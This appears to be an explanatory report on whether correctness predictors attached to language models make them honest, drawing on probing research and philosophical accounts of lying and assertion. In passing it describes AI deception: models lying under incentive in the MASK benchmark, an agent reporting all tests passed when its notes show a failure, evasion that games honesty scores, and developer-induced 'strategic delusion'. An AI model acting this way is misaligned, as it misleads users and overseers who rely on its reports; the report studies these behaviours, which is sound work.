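# Whether a Correctness Predictor Attached to a Language Model Makes the Model Honest

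## How a correctness predictor is built, and the question it raises

A correctness predictor is a small component that outputs the probability that a language model's answer is right. It learns from a record of the model's past successes and failures. Most correctness predictors use the numbers that the model computes internally as it produces each token (a word or part of a word). Engineers propose them for tasks such as choosing which answers a person should check or which questions to send to a larger model. Some of the researchers who build them also give honesty as a goal. Whether a predictor makes the model honest is harder to assess, because it depends on whether the predictor's output counts as something the model tells people.

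Suppose a user asks a model which US state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013. The model replies "Wyoming", with no hedge, but the right answer is Idaho. Meanwhile, an attached predictor estimates a 0.18 probability that the model can answer this question correctly. The question and the 0.18 come from a real experiment. The reply is invented for this report, as are the four versions below of what happens to the number next.

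1. The logged case: the system writes 0.18 to a file that only the developers read. The user sees "Wyoming" and nothing else.
2. The displayed case: the interface prints "18% likely to be correct" beside the answer.
3. The relayed case: software inserts the 0.18 into the model's input, and the model writes, "Wyoming, but there is only an 18% chance that this is right."
4. The trained case: developers have trained the model to state what the predictor would have shown, and have then removed the predictor. The model writes the same sentence as in the relayed case, with no number supplied to it.

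All four have the same answer and the same number, but they differ in who sees the number and which part of the system puts it into words.

Strong models still often answer without hedging when they don't know the answer. In September 2026 the testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) measured a hallucination rate of 51% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on its test of factual knowledge, down from 92% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The rate is roughly how often a model guesses when it does not have the right answer.

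### From activations to a number

A language model is a stack of layers. For each token of text, every layer computes a long list of numbers called its activations, or hidden state. Gemma-2-2b-it, a small open model, has 26 layers, and each list has 2,304 numbers. The model's ordinary output layer turns the last layer's list into a probability for every possible next token. An engineer can add a second output layer, called a value head, that takes the same list and returns a single number. A probe is a small classifier that also takes activations as input, but researchers train it without changing the model.

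The arithmetic is short. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, fitted a predictor of this kind to gemma-2-2b-it. It computes

$$\hat{p} = \sigma(\mathbf{w}^{\top}\mathbf{z} + b)$$

where $\mathbf{z}$ is the final layer's list after rescaling each entry to a common range, $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of 2,304 learned weights, $b$ is one more learned number, and $\sigma$ is a function that squeezes any value into the interval from 0 to 1. They read the activations at the last token of the question and answer together, since that is the only position with the whole text behind it. Fitting the 2,305 parameters to about 75,000 graded answers took under two minutes once the activations were on disk. What the predictor has learned amounts to a direction in the space of activations, along which right answers tend to lie further out than wrong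 ones.

### The P(IK) recipe

The idea in its present form goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022), a study from the AI company Anthropic. The researchers worked with two quantities that are easy to confuse. For P(True), they showed the model a proposed answer, asked whether it was true or false, and took the probability that the model gave to "True". That is a question about the world, even when the proposed answer came from the model. P(IK), short for "probability that I know", is a prediction about whether the model will get a question right, made without a proposed answer.

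To make training data, they put each trivia question to the model 30 times at temperature 1, which means drawing every token with exactly the probability that the model assigns to it, so that the answers vary. They graded each answer by comparing it with a reference string. If 20 of the 30 were right, the training set received 20 copies of the question with the label "I know" and 10 copies with the label "I don't know". They then trained with cross-entropy, a standard loss that penalises a prediction by the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label. For a prediction $p$ on this one question the total is

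$$L(p) = -20\log p - 10\log(1-p)$$

which is smallest where $20/p = 10/(1-p)$, that is, at $p = 2/3$. The copies are a roundabout way of teaching the head the fraction of samples that came out right, and Kadavath and colleagues use that fraction as the "ground truth" for P(IK).

The value head exists at every token position, but they used only the last token of the input, both to train it and to read it at test time. They also fine-tuned the whole model along with the head, because a freshly added head predicts nothing useful. The number therefore comes from a copy whose internal workings the training has changed, not from the original model that produced the 30 answers.

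The label records whether the model's sampled answers are correct, however it produced them, which is a looser standard than "knowing" the answer, as acknowledged in a footnote to the study. For example, a model that picks at random when asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four, so its P(IK) should be about 0.75.

Before settling on the value head, the team trained the model to answer the question "With what confidence could you answer this question?" in words, with 0%, 10%, 20% and so on up to 100% as the possible replies. They had hoped that this version would benefit from worked examples in the prompt when the questions were of an unfamiliar type. Early experiments showed no major gains, so they went on with the head, which they could also read at any point in a text. They thought the verbal approach was worth trying again, and later groups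 have done so, including Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*.

The same kind of training could have been applied to the model's words or to a number beside them, and the choice was made for a practical reason. Nobody had shown that the two were equivalent or that the number was more honest. A model trained to express doubt in words would tell the user who asked the rodeo question that it was unlikely to know the answer. If the training goes into the number instead, the model can answer "Wyoming" without mentioning any doubt, which is then visible only to someone who reads the head's output.

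### What counts as a good predictor

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and frequencies. Of the answers that receive 0.7, about 70% should be right. To put a figure on it, Kadavath and colleagues sort the predictions into ten bins of equal size and compare the average prediction in each bin, $x_i$, with the fraction that turned out right, $y_i$. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap:

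$$\text{ECE} = \frac{1}{10}\sum_{i=1}^{10} |y_i - x_i|$$

Discrimination is a separate quality, the ability to give right answers higher scores than wrong ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the chance that a randomly picked right answer scores higher than a randomly picked wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking. AUROC depends only on the order of the predictions, so halving every prediction would not change it.

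The Brier score is sensitive to both. It is the average squared difference between the prediction and the outcome, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower is better. A prediction of 0.18 scores about 0.03 if the answer is wrong and 0.67 if it is right. A predictor that always predicts 0.5 scores 0.25.

A predictor can be calibrated but useless. In the tests by Alves and Vermeersch, the model answered 81% of questions correctly, so a predictor that always returned 0.81 would have no calibration error but would carry no information about any particular answer. They compared their head with several other predictors, including a classifier that reads only the model's input and output text, and a self-score that the model writes along with its answer. The last column of the table gives the Brier score after Platt scaling, a correction that stretches or shifts each predictor's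 scores without changing their order.

| Predictor | AUROC | ECE | Brier | Brier after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head on activations | 0.88 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Text-only classifier (linear) | 0.80 | 0.23 | 0.175 | 0.10 |
| Model's own stated score | 0.57 | 0.07 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| Constant 0.81 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

The model's stated score had a third of the head's ECE because it stayed close to the average accuracy. It took only eight distinct values across 10,705 answers and barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The head's scores were badly scaled, partly because its training gave less weight to correct answers, but bad scaling is easy to fix, unlike bad ranking. AUROC, which measures how well scores rank right answers above wrong ones, is therefore also needed to judge a system described as "well calibrated".

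These figures come from one small model, and 98.5% of the questions were reading comprehension with the answer in a supplied passage. On the remaining 164 questions, which target common misconceptions, the head scored only 0.62. Asking the model to judge its answer in a separate call did about as well (0.66, with widely overlapping error bars). A larger model might be much better at expressing its uncertainty in words.

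### How well P(IK) worked, and where it did not

The 52-billion-parameter version of P(IK) was very well calibrated on trivia questions left out of its training, with an AUROC of 0.864. Kadavath and colleagues then tested the trivia-trained predictor on other tasks and compared it with one trained on trivia, arithmetic, Python programming and LAMBADA, which tests filling in a missing word in a story. Neither predictor was trained on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

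| Task | AUROC, trivia training | AUROC, four-task training | Brier, trivia training | Brier, four-task training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.864 | 0.873 | 0.151 | 0.145 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 | 0.194 | 0.042 |
| LAMBADA | 0.606 | 0.853 | 0.431 | 0.108 |
| Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 | 0.164 | 0.109 |
| GSM8K | 0.624 | 0.752 | 0.200 | 0.121 |

In the arithmetic row, the trivia-trained predictor ranked the sums more accurately than it ranked trivia questions, but its probabilities were poorly scaled and its Brier score was worse. On LAMBADA, both the ranking and the scale were poor. The predictor gave low probabilities to almost everything, including passages that the model could complete, and its Brier score of 0.431 is far worse than the 0.25 that always predicting 0.5 would earn. A prediction of 0.18 on one of those passages would have indicated little more than that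 the predictor was unfamiliar with the task. Training on the task largely fixed the problem, so the information was available, but a user who sees only the number cannot tell whether it reflects a likely error or an unfamiliar task.

The result for the rodeo question is more encouraging. P(IK) was 18% for the question alone and rose to 78% when the researchers added a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame to the prompt, although the predictor had not been trained with such articles. Adding articles also raised P(IK) on average across TriviaQA, and shorter articles, in which the answer is presumably easier to find, raised it more than longer ones. On the mathematics problems, P(IK) generally rose as the prompt included more of a correct hint. Misleading hints also raised it, but less than good ones, and hints for a different problem lowered it.

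The predictor therefore responds to the information available to the model at that moment, and has not merely memorised which topics are hard. This doesn't show that it draws on information only the model has, because any competent reader of the prompt would also raise their estimate on seeing the article. Kadavath and colleagues tested whether P(IK) is specific to one model and found a small effect.

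### Three kinds of predictor

Later researchers have built correctness predictors in three main ways, which differ in how closely the correctness score is tied to the model that gives the answer.

A probe on a frozen model doesn't change the model's answers. In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) built one with almost no training. They recorded a model's activations at the end of each question, before it answered, and averaged them separately for the questions it later answered correctly and those it answered incorrectly. They used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. As few as 160 examples gave solid results. With Llama 3.3 70B, the largest of their six models, the direction found on trivia reached an AUROC of 0.826 on other trivia questions and 0.880 on naming the country a city belongs to. On GSM8K it scored 0.499,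 no better than chance.

Activations read before the answer predict correctness less well when the model does much of its reasoning afterwards. *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) probed GPT-OSS-20B, an open model that can reason at length before it replies, on mathematics problems. Raising the model's reasoning effort from low to high increased its accuracy from 86.6% to 92.0% but lowered the probe's AUROC from 0.78 to 0.64. A slightly more complex probe recovered most of the loss, which suggests that the information was still present but no longer lay along a single direction.

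Other researchers, including Kadavath and colleagues, train a head together with the model. *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) describes a lighter version, which keeps the original weights fixed, inserts small trainable modules throughout the network, and trains them along with a linear head that outputs a confidence before the model answers. Most of the training needs no answer key. The head first learns to predict how often the model's repeated answers agree with one another, and about 1,000 graded questions are then enough to calibrate that prediction to actual accuracy. Because such training changes the states that the head reads, it is less clear than with a probe on a frozen model that the head has found something the model already contained.

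A separate model can also predict correctness from text alone. Xiao, Patil and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Correctness Models*, fine-tuned one 8-billion-parameter model on the graded answers of eight models. It receives the question, the response and the name of the model that wrote the response, and the probability it gives to the word "yes" is its estimate that the response is correct. They found that a model has little or no advantage over an unrelated model in predicting its own correctness.

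These methods overlap in practice. *HARISSA* (2026) fine-tunes a model with prediction heads, discards the heads, and then fits probes to the tuned model. The name P(IK) also covers different methods. The original involved retraining the entire network, but *Grounded or Guessing?* (2026) uses the name for a small classifier on a frozen model. Two systems that both report a "P(IK) of 0.18" may therefore have computed it quite differently.

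A predictor can be accurate on familiar questions without reflecting what the model itself takes to be likely. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues also trained a predictor on the wording of the question alone, and on trivia it beat the activation probe for five of their six models. When the subject changed, the probe did better, winning 17 of the 18 comparisons on the three other factual datasets. This is decent evidence that the activations contain information about the model that the question does not. On simple sums, however, the probe did worse than Llama 3.3 70B's stated confidence, with an AUROC of 0.835 against 0.913.

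### The question

Researchers already describe these systems in ways that assume different answers about whether they make a model honest. Ni and colleagues call their method "honesty alignment" and write of the model expressing its confidence, although an added head produces the confidence as a number and the answer itself may be no more hedged than before. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) treats training a model to respond honestly and detecting its lies as separate tasks. It presents probes as detectors, and a detector can work perfectly even if the model continues to lie.

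The question is whether the 0.18 counts as the model being honest about "Wyoming" or is only information about the model that someone else extracted. One view is that it counts as honesty, because the number comes from the system's own internal states and correctly conveys how likely the system is to be right. The opposing view is that honesty depends on what a speaker asserts, and the model asserted "Wyoming" without expressing any doubt, regardless of what an attached instrument showed.

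## Conceptual analysis: what definitions of honesty and lying say about the case

Most definitions of honesty compare what a speaker states with what the speaker believes. The model states "Wyoming" and holds the same beliefs whether the number is logged or displayed, because the interface adds the number separately. A definition based only on the model's words and beliefs therefore treats the two cases alike. The displayed 18% can affect the model's honesty only if honesty covers more than the model's own speech.

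### Saying only what one believes

Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021), in *Truthful AI*, a proposal from researchers at Oxford and OpenAI for standards on what AI systems may state, put the simplest definition into logical notation. For every statement $S$:

$$\text{Honest} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{believes}(S))$$

$$\text{Truthful} := \forall S\,(\text{states}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

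$$\text{Undeluded} := \forall S\,(\text{believes}(S) \Rightarrow \text{true}(S))$$

A system that states only what it believes will state only truths if all its beliefs are true. If some of its beliefs are false, it can be honest and still say false things. Cardiff University's *Honesty and Radically Opposing Views* gives the example of James, who grew up in a cult and tells people that the world will end in ten days. James is wrong but honest, because he believes what he says. If he told them it would end in one day, while still believing it would be ten, he would fall short of honesty.

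"Wyoming" is false, so the model is not truthful in the logged and displayed cases. It may still be honest, if it believes what it states, and the 0.18 doesn't settle whether it does. A model could be as convinced of Wyoming as James is of the apocalypse, while a predictor trained on its past results has learned that it usually gets such questions wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) points out that the definition of honesty has to depend on whether a question calls for a best guess or a credence (a degree of belief, expressed as a probability). "Wyoming" could be an honest best guess even at 18%, because it's possible that no other state scored higher.

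In the relayed and trained cases, the model makes a different statement, that "Wyoming" has only an 18% chance of being right. That can be accurate even though the hall of fame is in Idaho, if about 18% of the answers given that figure are correct. To be honest, the model must also believe the figure. The figure can come from software, because people honestly pass on forecasts that they accept but did not make. But a model that merely copies the figure into its reply has not accepted it.

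An implication is true whenever its first half is false, so a system that never states anything satisfies the definition of honesty. Evans and colleagues acknowledge that a system with no beliefs and no statements would meet all three conditions. They therefore want developers to aim not only for honesty but also for a higher chance that the system will state a truth when asked about it. In the logged case, even if the model believes, in whatever sense a model can, that it probably doesn't know the answer, leaving that out doesn't violate the definition, which restricts what the model states but doesn't require it to volunteer anything.

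They worry more about enforcing honesty on its own. If training rewards a system for stating a certain falsehood and penalises it for stating what it does not believe, the system can meet both demands by coming to believe the falsehood. They call this "strategic delusion", and add that a developer could induce it deliberately, then deploy the system where its false beliefs mislead users most. A correctness predictor would be useful here because its training labels come from an answer key, so it might flag a falsehood the model sincerely believes. For the same reason, a low score is not evidence that the model is saying something it does not believe.

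Evans and colleagues prefer a standard that does not mention belief. They say an AI system should avoid "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have recognised this. The assessment considers what information the system had. This counts against the system in the logged case, because it had computed a 0.18 chance of success and the user still received an unhedged answer. Adding a predictor to a model and hiding its output does not change how honest the model is, but it makes the model's unhedged errors harder to excuse.

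All of these tests apply to a statement at the moment the speaker makes it. *Honest but Wrong* (2026) adds a duty of "persistent honesty", under which a speaker should retract an assertion that it no longer believes. This duty matters when the score arrives after the model has said "Wyoming", as it would with Alves and Vermeersch's head. If software then feeds the score back and the model comes to doubt its answer, persistent honesty requires it to retract the answer. If the score goes only to a log, the model's belief doesn't change and the duty doesn't arise. A developer could therefore prevent the duty from arising by withholding the score from the model, which is a weakness of the rule when applied to machines.

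### Broader uses of the word

AI developers often use "honest" to mean much more than a match between statements and beliefs. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) set out Anthropic's aim of building assistants that are "helpful, honest, and harmless". They want an honest assistant to give accurate information, have calibrated confidence and express uncertainty without misleading users. They also want it to be honest about its own knowledge and, where it has the information, its internal state. They write that imitating the replies expected from a humble expert isn't enough.

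That last condition separates the relayed and trained cases from a model that has only learned a modest tone. Attaching "I might be wrong" to every answer gives the user no information about Wyoming in particular, whereas the 18% is specific to the question. But Askell and colleagues want the assistant to express its uncertainty to people, and in the logged case it doesn't.

Kadavath and colleagues, whose P(IK) predictor supplied the 0.18, use honesty as an "umbrella term" for truthfulness, calibration, self-knowledge, explainability and non-deceptiveness. Because the term includes calibration, a reader could easily infer that a system with a calibrated head is more honest. Kadavath and colleagues claim only that the ability to recognise what one does and does not know is a prerequisite for training honest systems, which they would eventually like to do. A system can meet that prerequisite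 without being honest, just as a person who knows she is guessing may not say so.

*A Survey on the Honesty of Large Language Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reviews how other researchers use the term "honesty" and defines it in two parts. An honest model needs both self-knowledge, meaning that it recognises what it knows and what it doesn't, and self-expression, meaning that it conveys its knowledge faithfully. The survey cites research in which models appear to have the right information internally but fail to express it, so self-knowledge does not guarantee self-expression.

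In the logged case, the predictor supplies at most self-knowledge, and even that is a generous description, since only the developers have the number. In the displayed case, the user gets the information, but the model hasn't expressed it. In the relayed case, the model expresses it, but the knowledge came from outside the model. Only in the trained case could the model meet both conditions unaided, and only if the figure it states reflects what it knows rather than a habit of attaching low numbers to obscure questions.

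Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, wanted a definition that they could score automatically, and took one from the *Analects* of Confucius. By their definition, an honest model answers the questions it knows and admits it when it does not know. They have no direct access to a model's knowledge, so they approximate it by whether the model can answer correctly. Their scoring rule multiplies two numbers. The first is 1 if the model knows the answer and −1 if it doesn't. The second is 1 for a correct answer, 0 for a wrong one and −1 for a reply such as "I'm not able to answer". The response earns a point only when the product is 1.

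A wrong answer makes the product zero regardless of what the model knows, so "Wyoming" scores 0. Read literally, the rule also gives 0 to "Wyoming, but there is only an 18% chance that this is right", because that response contains a wrong answer and none of the phrases that count as a refusal. A sincere mistake scores 0 too, so James could not pass. The rule is a reasonable target for training a model to decline questions, but it measures honesty only where knowing an answer and getting it right coincide.

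### What counts as a lie

A speaker can fall short of honesty without lying, and the logged case may be an example. James Mahon's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2008) gives the traditional definition of lying. To lie is to tell another person something one believes to be false, intending that they believe it. The statement need not be false. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner lies to his interrogators by saying that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery, and the comrade turns out to be there. So whether the model lied about the rodeo question does not depend on which state is correct.

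"Wyoming" is plainly a statement to someone, but it is doubtful whether the model meets the conditions of belief and intention. If 0.18 were the model's own credence in "Wyoming", one could argue that it believed the answer was false, since it would put the chance of that at 82%. But P(IK) estimates how often the model will get the question right, which is not obviously the same as how strongly it believes the particular answer it gives. The model may have no view and simply name a plausible state.

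Definitions disagree about a speaker with no view. On the traditional definition such a speaker does not lie, because lying requires a belief that the statement is false. *Formalizing the Moral Evaluation of Speech Acts* (2026) has a wider test, under which a speech act is dishonest if the speaker does not believe what they assert. Evans and colleagues' definition of honesty has the same consequence. A flat guess can therefore be dishonest without being a lie, and this is probably the best description of "Wyoming" if the model had no settled belief. (A flat answer may also misrepresent a degree of confidence, which is hard to capture in terms of believing or not believing.)

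Leaving out the 0.18 does not make the answer a lie on the traditional definition either, because a lie requires a statement and an omission is not a statement. The encyclopedia reports a minority view that withholding information with intent to deceive is lying. On that view, someone may well be lying in the logged case, but it is more likely the company, because its staff can read the number and its customers cannot.

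The intention to deceive is the hardest condition to apply to a machine. *Lying and Deception* notes that some philosophers argue lying doesn't require it. Evans and colleagues replace it with a condition an engineer could look for. They define an AI "lie" as a false statement that some process has strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no pressure towards making it true. An ordinary wrong guess at a trivia question doesn't meet this definition, since training on trivia usually rewards correct answers.

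Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, keep belief in the definition and try to measure it. They count a model as lying when it makes a statement $S$ that differs from its belief $B$, with the intent that someone believe $S$. They first obtain $S$ with a prompt that gives the model a reason to say something false, such as a request to write a press statement. To find $B$, they ask the model about the same fact three times with no incentive to deceive, and for yes-or-no facts they add two indirect questions. They record "no belief" if the answers are inconsistent, and otherwise compare $S$ with $B$.

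Applying this procedure to the rodeo question shows that a correctness score is little help in identifying lies. A P(IK) of 0.18 means that about five of 30 sampled answers are right. The predictor's target is the same whether the other 25 are all "Wyoming" or are spread over a dozen states. If they are all "Wyoming", neutral questioning would probably find a stable belief in Wyoming, and the model's answer would be honest but inaccurate. If they are spread over many states, it would probably find no belief, and the answer would not count as a lie.

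The benchmark's results support distinguishing accuracy from honesty. Across 27 models available in early 2025, the computing power used in training correlated strongly with accuracy (0.87) and negatively with honesty (−0.60). More accurate models were no less likely to contradict what they said under neutral questioning. But the honesty score has the same loophole as the logical definition. It is one minus the proportion of lies, and evasion does not count as a lie, so a model that evaded every question would score perfectly. Ren and colleagues therefore report evasions separately.

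A definition from October 2026 is stricter about evidence. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Honesty Testing of LLMs and AI Agents*, treat dishonesty as a type of software defect. An "honesty bug" occurs when a system that is supposed to communicate faithfully makes an explicit claim that conflicts with its inner judgment at the time. With $j_p$ for the judgment about a proposition $p$, and $S$ returning 1 for affirmation and 0 for negation, there is a bug if

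$$\exists p : S(j_p, p) \neq S(y, p)$$

where $y$ is the output. Their example is an agent whose reasoning notes record that a software test failed, and which then reports that all tests passed.

For "Wyoming", the output clearly affirms the proposition, but it is unclear whether the judgment negates it. The definition covers only propositions that the output and the judgment each definitely affirm or negate, and it excludes omissions, implied claims and differences in confidence. It therefore excludes both things that seem wrong with the answer, which are the implied claim that the model knows what it is talking about and the difference in confidence between a flat answer and a prediction of 0.18. Xiao, Wu and colleagues accept only the model's original reasoning text as direct evidence of judgment. Without sufficient evidence the verdict is "inconclusive", which seems right when all anyone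 has is a prediction of success.

Other kinds of readout could help to apply such definitions. The *Singapore Consensus* (2025), a list of AI safety research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, notes that researchers can sometimes determine from a model's internals what it assesses to be true. Where they cannot, it calls the concept of honesty "operationally undefined". A probe that showed the model representing "Idaho" as the answer while it wrote "Wyoming" would be good evidence that the model was dishonest, so it would be strange to count the probe's output as the model's own candour.

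### Honesty as a character trait

The definitions so far mostly judge single statements, while philosophers who write about honesty as a virtue ask what kind of speaker someone is. In *Truth and Truthfulness* (2002), Bernard Williams divided the virtues of truth into accuracy, which is taking care to get one's beliefs right, and sincerity, which is saying what one actually believes. A correctness predictor supports accuracy by helping someone find out how reliable the model's answers are, but the model can remain as sincere or insincere as before.

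Christian Miller's account is the most detailed recent one. Byerly (2022), in *Intellectual Honesty and Intellectual Transparency*, quotes its central claim that honesty is a reliable disposition "to not distort the facts as the agent sees them". The distortion has to be intentional, though the intention may be unconscious, and the honest person must avoid it for good motives. In an interview in Orbiter's *The Neglected Virtue*, Miller stresses that a virtue is "not a one-off action". An honest person is honest in the courtroom, at the bar and at home. A single well-placed estimate of 18% is therefore no evidence of the trait. The trained model would have to express doubt across unfamiliar subjects and when users pressed it for a confident answer.

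Dougherty (2024), in *Honesty and the Truth*, objects to the words "as the agent sees them". On Dougherty's view, an honest act requires an intention to express the truth, and an ideally honest act succeeds in expressing it. A sincere but wrong answer of "Wyoming" would be honest, but not ideally so. Dougherty argues partly that people value honesty because it lets them learn about the world through others, and not just about others' minds. This is the best philosophical support for the displayed case, since a user who sees "18% likely to be correct" gets much of what people value honesty for. It doesn't follow that the model was honest, because a good road map also lets people learn about the world through others' work without itself being honest.

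Silence is a problem for Miller's account too, and Byerly's discussion of it closely fits the logged case. Miller considers a husband whose wife asks whether he went home with another woman, and who walks away without answering. Miller counts this as dishonest because the husband is trying to mislead her. Byerly changes the story so that the husband doesn't care whether she learns the truth. He then has no intention to mislead her, so he is no longer clearly dishonest on Miller's account. A model that answers "Wyoming" without mentioning doubt, because nothing in its training gave it a reason to, is more like the indifferent husband than the deceitful one.

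The indifferent husband lacks what Byerly calls intellectual transparency, a tendency to share one's perspective faithfully in order to help other people's inquiries. It takes skill both to work out one's perspective and to communicate it. Byerly finds it unclear whether honesty, on Miller's account, requires either skill. A predictor could stand in for the skill of working out one's perspective, but it does not provide the tendency to share it.

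### Verdicts on the four cases

The table applies the main definitions to the model, not to the company that runs it. "Passes" assumes that the 18% is well calibrated.

| Definition | Logged | Displayed | Relayed | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States only what it believes (Evans and colleagues) | Passes if it believes "Wyoming" | Same as logged | Passes if it accepts the 18% | Passes if it believes the 18% |
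| Avoids negligent falsehoods (Evans and colleagues) | Fails | Fails, unless the display counts as part of the answer | Passes | Passes |
| Self-knowledge and self-expression (Li and colleagues) | Fails on expression | Fails on expression | Expresses borrowed knowledge | Passes if the figure reflects its own knowledge |
| Does not lie (traditional; Ren and colleagues) | No lie shown | No lie shown | No lie shown | No lie shown |
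| No honesty bug (Xiao, Wu and colleagues) | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive | Inconclusive |
| Disposition not to distort (Miller) | No evidence of the trait | No evidence of the trait | Little evidence | Possible, if consistent and if models can have motives |

No definition in the table counts a score that is only logged toward the model's honesty. Displaying the score to the user counts only if the interface is treated as part of what the model says. The definitions of lying barely distinguish the cases, because they require a conflict between what the model says and what it believes, and a correctness score does not establish one.

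### The silent person in the scanner

The difference between transparency and honesty is easier to see in a person. If a witness sat in a brain scanner that displayed her confidence in any claim, a lawyer could ask her where the hall of fame is and, even if she said nothing, read 0.18 for Wyoming on the screen. He would learn how confident she is without her telling him anything. According to this argument, she would be transparent without being honest, and the same is true of a model with a predictor attached.

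Her silence weakens the example. Under Evans and colleagues' definition, she counts as honest, if only trivially, because she has stated nothing that she doesn't believe. The model does speak, so a closer parallel is a witness who answers "Wyoming" with complete assurance while the screen shows 0.18. If she was bluffing, she is still bluffing even though the scan reveals it to the lawyer. The verdict changes if she says, "Wyoming, but check the screen before you rely on me." She is then using the scanner to convey her doubt, and it no longer matters that the figure came from an instrument. The relayed case resembles this, except that the software, rather than the speaker, introduces the number.

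One could object that a value head is less separate from the model than the scanner is from the witness, because it may share nearly all of its computation with the model and ship in the same product. Evans and colleagues describe a company spokesperson who sincerely says something that other staff know to be false. They think we might say that the company has lied even though the spokesperson has not. In the logged case, the model is in the spokesperson's position, and the company is giving customers unqualified answers while holding evidence that some of those answers are guesses. Displaying the number would make the company more candid, which is worthwhile, but this is a claim about the company rather than the model. Whether the displayed number counts as anyone's speech needs a separate argument.

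A different reply is that terms for character do not suit machines. On Miller's account, an honest person has good motives and practical wisdom. If models have neither, no model is honest, even in the trained case, and this is no more a defect in a model than it is in a thermometer. The scanner argument then shows nothing special about readouts.

This is a fair objection to definitions that depend on motives, but it does not show that the model in the logged case is honest. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) defines "epistemic honesty" as a disposition to make claims in proportion to one's justification, and measures it from behaviour alone. It tests whether a model holds back when it should, avoids unqualified false assertions, and states confidence that tracks its correctness when it does answer. A model that replies only "Wyoming" has not held back, has made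 an unqualified false assertion and has stated no confidence. An unseen score of 0.18 does not change this. The trained model could do well on the last two measures without anyone deciding whether it has a character.

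## Conceptual analysis: whether a readout asserts anything, and who asserts it

The "18% likely to be correct" displayed beside "Wyoming" can count toward anyone's honesty only if someone or something is asserting it. Philosophers of language have long debated what makes a sound or mark an assertion, and several have recently applied their theories to chatbots. They discuss the chatbot's text, but much of their reasoning also applies to a number displayed beside it.

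### Evidence and telling

In "Meaning" (1957), Paul Grice contrasted two uses of the verb "mean". Spots on a child's face mean measles only if the child has measles, and Grice called this kind of meaning "natural". Three rings on a bus bell mean that the bus is full even if the conductor has miscounted, because the conductor is using them to communicate that.

Leighton (2026) explains in *Do LLMs Speak?* that to mean something in the conductor's way, a speaker must intend the audience to form a belief, intend them to recognise that intention, and intend that recognition to be part of their reason for forming the belief. Someone who shouts "Fire!" in a theatre because of a nervous tic doesn't mean anything by it, even if everyone runs for the exits.

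Grice also compared two ways of revealing an affair to a husband. A photograph of his wife with another man would convince him even if he found it on the floor. A drawing of the same scene would convince him only if he recognised that the artist was trying to tell him something. The 0.18 is more like the photograph, because a developer who finds it in a log learns as much as a user who reads it on a screen, and neither has to assume that the predictor was trying to inform them.

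Richard Moran drew a related contrast between telling and evidence in "Getting Told and Being Believed" (2005). A person who tells you something takes responsibility for its truth and offers you that assurance as a reason to believe it. Evidence gives you a reason without anyone's assurance, but it can lose its value if someone has arranged it. For example, a footprint is no longer good evidence once a detective learns that someone left it deliberately to make the police believe something. Speakers always choose their words deliberately to make people believe things, but listeners don't trust them less for it.

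Moran's contrast suggests a test for readouts. If developers discovered that a model had learned to shift its activations to control the number the predictor returned, they would stop trusting the predictor, as the detective stops trusting the footprint. But a user has no reason to distrust the sentence "there is only an 18% chance that this is right" merely because the model wrote it to inform them. Developers who rely on the 0.18 are therefore treating it as evidence about the model, not as something the model has told them.

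*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (Almotahari, 2025) describes this contrast in terms borrowed from the philosopher Edward Craig. An informant tells people things, whereas people can learn from an indicator, such as a reliable clock, just by observing it. Almotahari suggests that language models may be purely indicators. If so, neither "Wyoming" nor the 0.18 is a case of telling someone something.

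Displaying the readout complicates the question, because the user sees an English phrase, "18% likely to be correct", rather than the bare output of a formula. A designer chose those words, chose to show a probability instead of a coloured bar, and decided that customers should see it. When a nurse looks at a child's spots and writes "probably measles" on the chart, the spots are evidence and the note is an assertion. The predictor's number is likewise evidence, but the phrase around it may be somebody's assertion. If so, the natural candidate for the speaker is whoever put the phrase there.

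### What assertion requires of a speaker

To assert something is, roughly, to put it forward as true. Ludwig's *Proxy Assertion* cites a division of theories of assertion into four families, which treat asserting as expressing an attitude, making a move in a practice defined by certain rules, proposing to add something to what the participants in a conversation take for granted, or undertaking a commitment.

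The view that assertion expresses belief explains a puzzle from G. E. Moore. "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is" could easily be true, yet nobody can sensibly assert it. By asserting the first half, speakers represent themselves as believing it, and then deny that they do. The absurdity disappears if they are only reading the words aloud.

Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models understand this. They asked the models whether such a sentence makes sense when a speaker called Robin asserts it, and again when Robin reads the first half aloud from a school worksheet and adds the second half as a comment. The models accepted the sentence more often in the worksheet case, by 53 percentage points on average when they reasoned before answering and by 40 when they didn't. When the worksheet contained a different sentence from the one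 Robin doubted, acceptance barely rose, or fell. So the models were responding to whether Robin asserted the first half or only read it aloud.

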